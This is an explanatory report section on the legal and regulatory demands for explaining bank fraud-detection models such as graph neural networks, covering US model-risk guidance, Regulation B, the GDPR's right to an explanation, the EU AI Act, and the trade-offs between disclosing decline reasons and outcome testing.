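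According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026), the old guidance had three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what actually happened. None of them requires an explanation of every decision. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps all three. On conceptual soundness, the agencies write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than a theoretical review. A bank could therefore study which features its GNN responds to, or compare the GNN's results with those of XGBoost on the same payments.

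The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers boosted trees and graph networks but not generative or agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to write case reports has to choose its own controls for that model. The agencies plan to ask banks about their use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

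The same text allows for vendors keeping their code, data and methods private. The agencies recommend that a bank understand the vendor's design as well as it can and keep checking the model's accuracy. An issuing bank can therefore use a card network's fraud score without being able to break it down, as long as it monitors how well the score predicts fraud.

Uddin and Aziz consider stable SHAP rankings suitable for SR 11-7 documentation, but SR 11-7 is no longer in force. Neither version sets a threshold for stability or calls for SHAP values.

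### Declined payments and closed accounts

The American rule that does require reasons is about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, must give the applicant a statement of the specific reasons or tell her that she can request one. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2022) quotes the wording. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

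Regulation B, which implements the Act, excludes most declined card payments from its definition of adverse action. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the term does not cover a refusal to authorise an account transaction at the point of sale. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official interpretation, gives the example of a refusal because heavy use of a credit card in a short period suggests fraud. Neither text distinguishes purchases in shops from purchases online. An American bank that declines the camera order therefore does not have to give a statement of reasons under this rule, whatever kind of model produced the score.

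Under Regulation B, a bank takes adverse action when it closes a credit account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to a whole class of accounts. If a graph model links a credit card account to a fraud ring and the bank closes the account, this is probably adverse action, so the bank needs reasons that it can put into words. "Your account shares a phone with forty other cards" is a specific reason, but "embedding dimension 17 was high" would not help the customer understand the decision. The rule mostly doesn't cover debit cards, because Regulation B applies only where the customer has a right to defer payment.

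Regulation B also bans discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and national origin, and the CFPB's commentary extends the ban to the characteristics of people with whom the customer associates. This creates a risk for graph models, which use data about linked people to score a customer. If the network learned to use the country that issued a linked person's card, a customer could get a higher fraud score because of her family's origins. A list of embedding dimensions would not show this, but a method that traces the score to the linked people's features could. A bank should also compare decline rates between groups of customers, since other features can act as proxies for national origin.

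### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

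The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her not creditworthy. The information the company sent her suggested her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

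The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

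The Court did not ask for a numerical contribution from each feature, so a bank could meet this standard without SHAP values, but not with embedding dimensions alone.

The ruling does not settle whether the right covers declined card payments. Most declines happen within milliseconds without human involvement, so the open question is whether they affect the customer significantly enough for the right to apply. The GDPR's example of a significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A customer who can pay with another card is affected much less than that, but one whose bank closes her account or blocks her only card may be affected as much.

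An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, also affects scores that banks buy. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court decided that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. If the same reasoning applied to fraud scores, a card network whose scores issuers follow almost automatically could have to provide the explanation, which would put the duty on the company that has the model.

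### Fraud detection under the AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The right to an explanation of individual decisions, in Article 86, also applies only to systems on the high-risk list in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the exception as covering only systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. A system that mainly looks for patterns and anomalies qualifies, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. The exception does not cover systems that detect money laundering, but these are usually outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness. A graph model that only scores card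 payments for fraud is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk under this point.

Reusing a fraud model for other purposes is riskier. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the Commission reads the exception for fraud detection narrowly and counts payment services among the essential services that point 5(b) protects. If a bank used its fraud embeddings in a model that sets credit limits, that model would probably be high-risk, and its explanations would have to account for the embeddings.

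None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

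### The validator, the investigator and the customer

American model-risk guidance is mainly about the needs of validators, the specialists who decide whether a bank should use a model. Validators want to know whether the model works on later payments, whether future data leaked into its graph, and whether its behaviour changes after retraining. An explanation of one payment is of little use to them, but feature contributions added up over thousands of payments help because they can expose a column that the model shouldn't rely on.

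An investigator needs to see the accounts and devices behind a single payment. None of the rules above requires a bank to give its investigators any explanation, although most explanation methods in this field are built for investigators.

The customer needs a short reason she can understand and a way to correct a mistake. Suppose the bank declines payment T because of earlier orders from the device used for it. The Court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. Changing the order's size or delivery address would not have helped, because the size had no effect and the address was already known. The payment would have gone through if she had used a device with no earlier orders. The only useful answer is therefore about the device, and it raises two problems.

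### What a reason gives away

The first problem is privacy, because the device's history may include other people's purchases. A full explanation would tell the customer that someone had placed two large orders from her device to new addresses. On a family tablet, that might reveal her husband's purchases, and on a second-hand phone, a stranger's.

Vague wording only partly protects the other people whose data an explanation draws on. Most devices are linked to only a few payments, so "other orders from this device" may refer to one or two people whom the customer can easily identify. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company which believes an explanation contains other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests case by case. No bank could do this for every declined payment, so a bank would probably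 tell customers that the reason was "the device's payment history" and keep the details for formal disputes.

Disclosing the reasons for a decline can also help criminals. A thief who learns that the phone caused the decline can buy another phone, and one who learns that orders above £500 get extra checks can order goods for £499. Some reasons are safer to disclose than others, because a delivery address where a criminal can collect parcels is harder to replace than a phone.

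The danger of explaining a declined payment also depends on who receives the explanation. When a thief uses a stolen card, the issuing bank would send the explanation to the real cardholder's registered contact details, and the thief would see only a failed payment. But if the shop displayed the reason at the checkout, the thief would see it. Fraudsters who open accounts under false names are harder to exclude because they can request explanations as customers.

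In the EU, however, secrecy doesn't justify a blanket refusal. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims such a secret must submit the information to the authority or court. Article 23 of the GDPR allows countries to restrict these rights by law, including to prevent crime, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

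### Readable inputs or tested outcomes

One response is to use only models with readable inputs. Such a model can still use the graph through named neighbour features, such as the number of cards on a device. The bank can then give a customer a specific reason, and a validator can question each column. Uddin and Aziz cite a related argument by Awasthi, who prefers models that people can read directly because SHAP explanations can vary between runs and carry no causal guarantee. This is stricter than requiring readable inputs, because nobody can read several hundred boosted trees even if every column has a clear name. A bank that followed Awasthi's argument would have to give up XGBoost as well.

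Restricting the inputs reduces performance only slightly on the public datasets, where tree models with neighbour averages usually matched or beat graph networks. The loss might be larger in live traffic. Ant International's large model, which uses graph embeddings, beat XGBoost there, but the trial did not isolate the graph's effect.

Google, which sells AI services to banks, takes the opposing view that extensive testing of outcomes should be the main way to satisfy regulators. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, supports a milder version, in which regulators would accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks and add safeguards. A Swiss banking-law commentary on that paper, cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, notes that strict explainability rules in effect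 shut out the most advanced models. It favours requiring more explanation for more critical uses.

Outcome testing misses declined payments because they never produce chargebacks. A bank can fill this gap by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline. If 40% of flagged payments were fraudulent, as in the earlier example, and the bank approved 50 of them, about 20 would be frauds, costing about £2,600 at the British average of £132 per case. The bank could then estimate the model's precision to within roughly 14 percentage points, and could narrow that range by repeating the exercise every month.

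A bad model can also produce good results. XGBoost scored almost perfectly on PaySim because of an artifact in the simulated balances, and a test on more data from the same simulator would have confirmed the score. Someone had to examine the columns to find the fault. Outcome tests can likewise miss a model that penalises customers for their neighbours' nationality, unless the bank breaks the results down by group.

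Outcome testing plus regular checks on what the model responds to seems enough for scoring individual payments, and American supervisors accept that combination. But a bank that closes an account or sets a credit limit may have to give the customer specific reasons, so it is safer to base those decisions on readable inputs, even if an opaque model flagged the account first.
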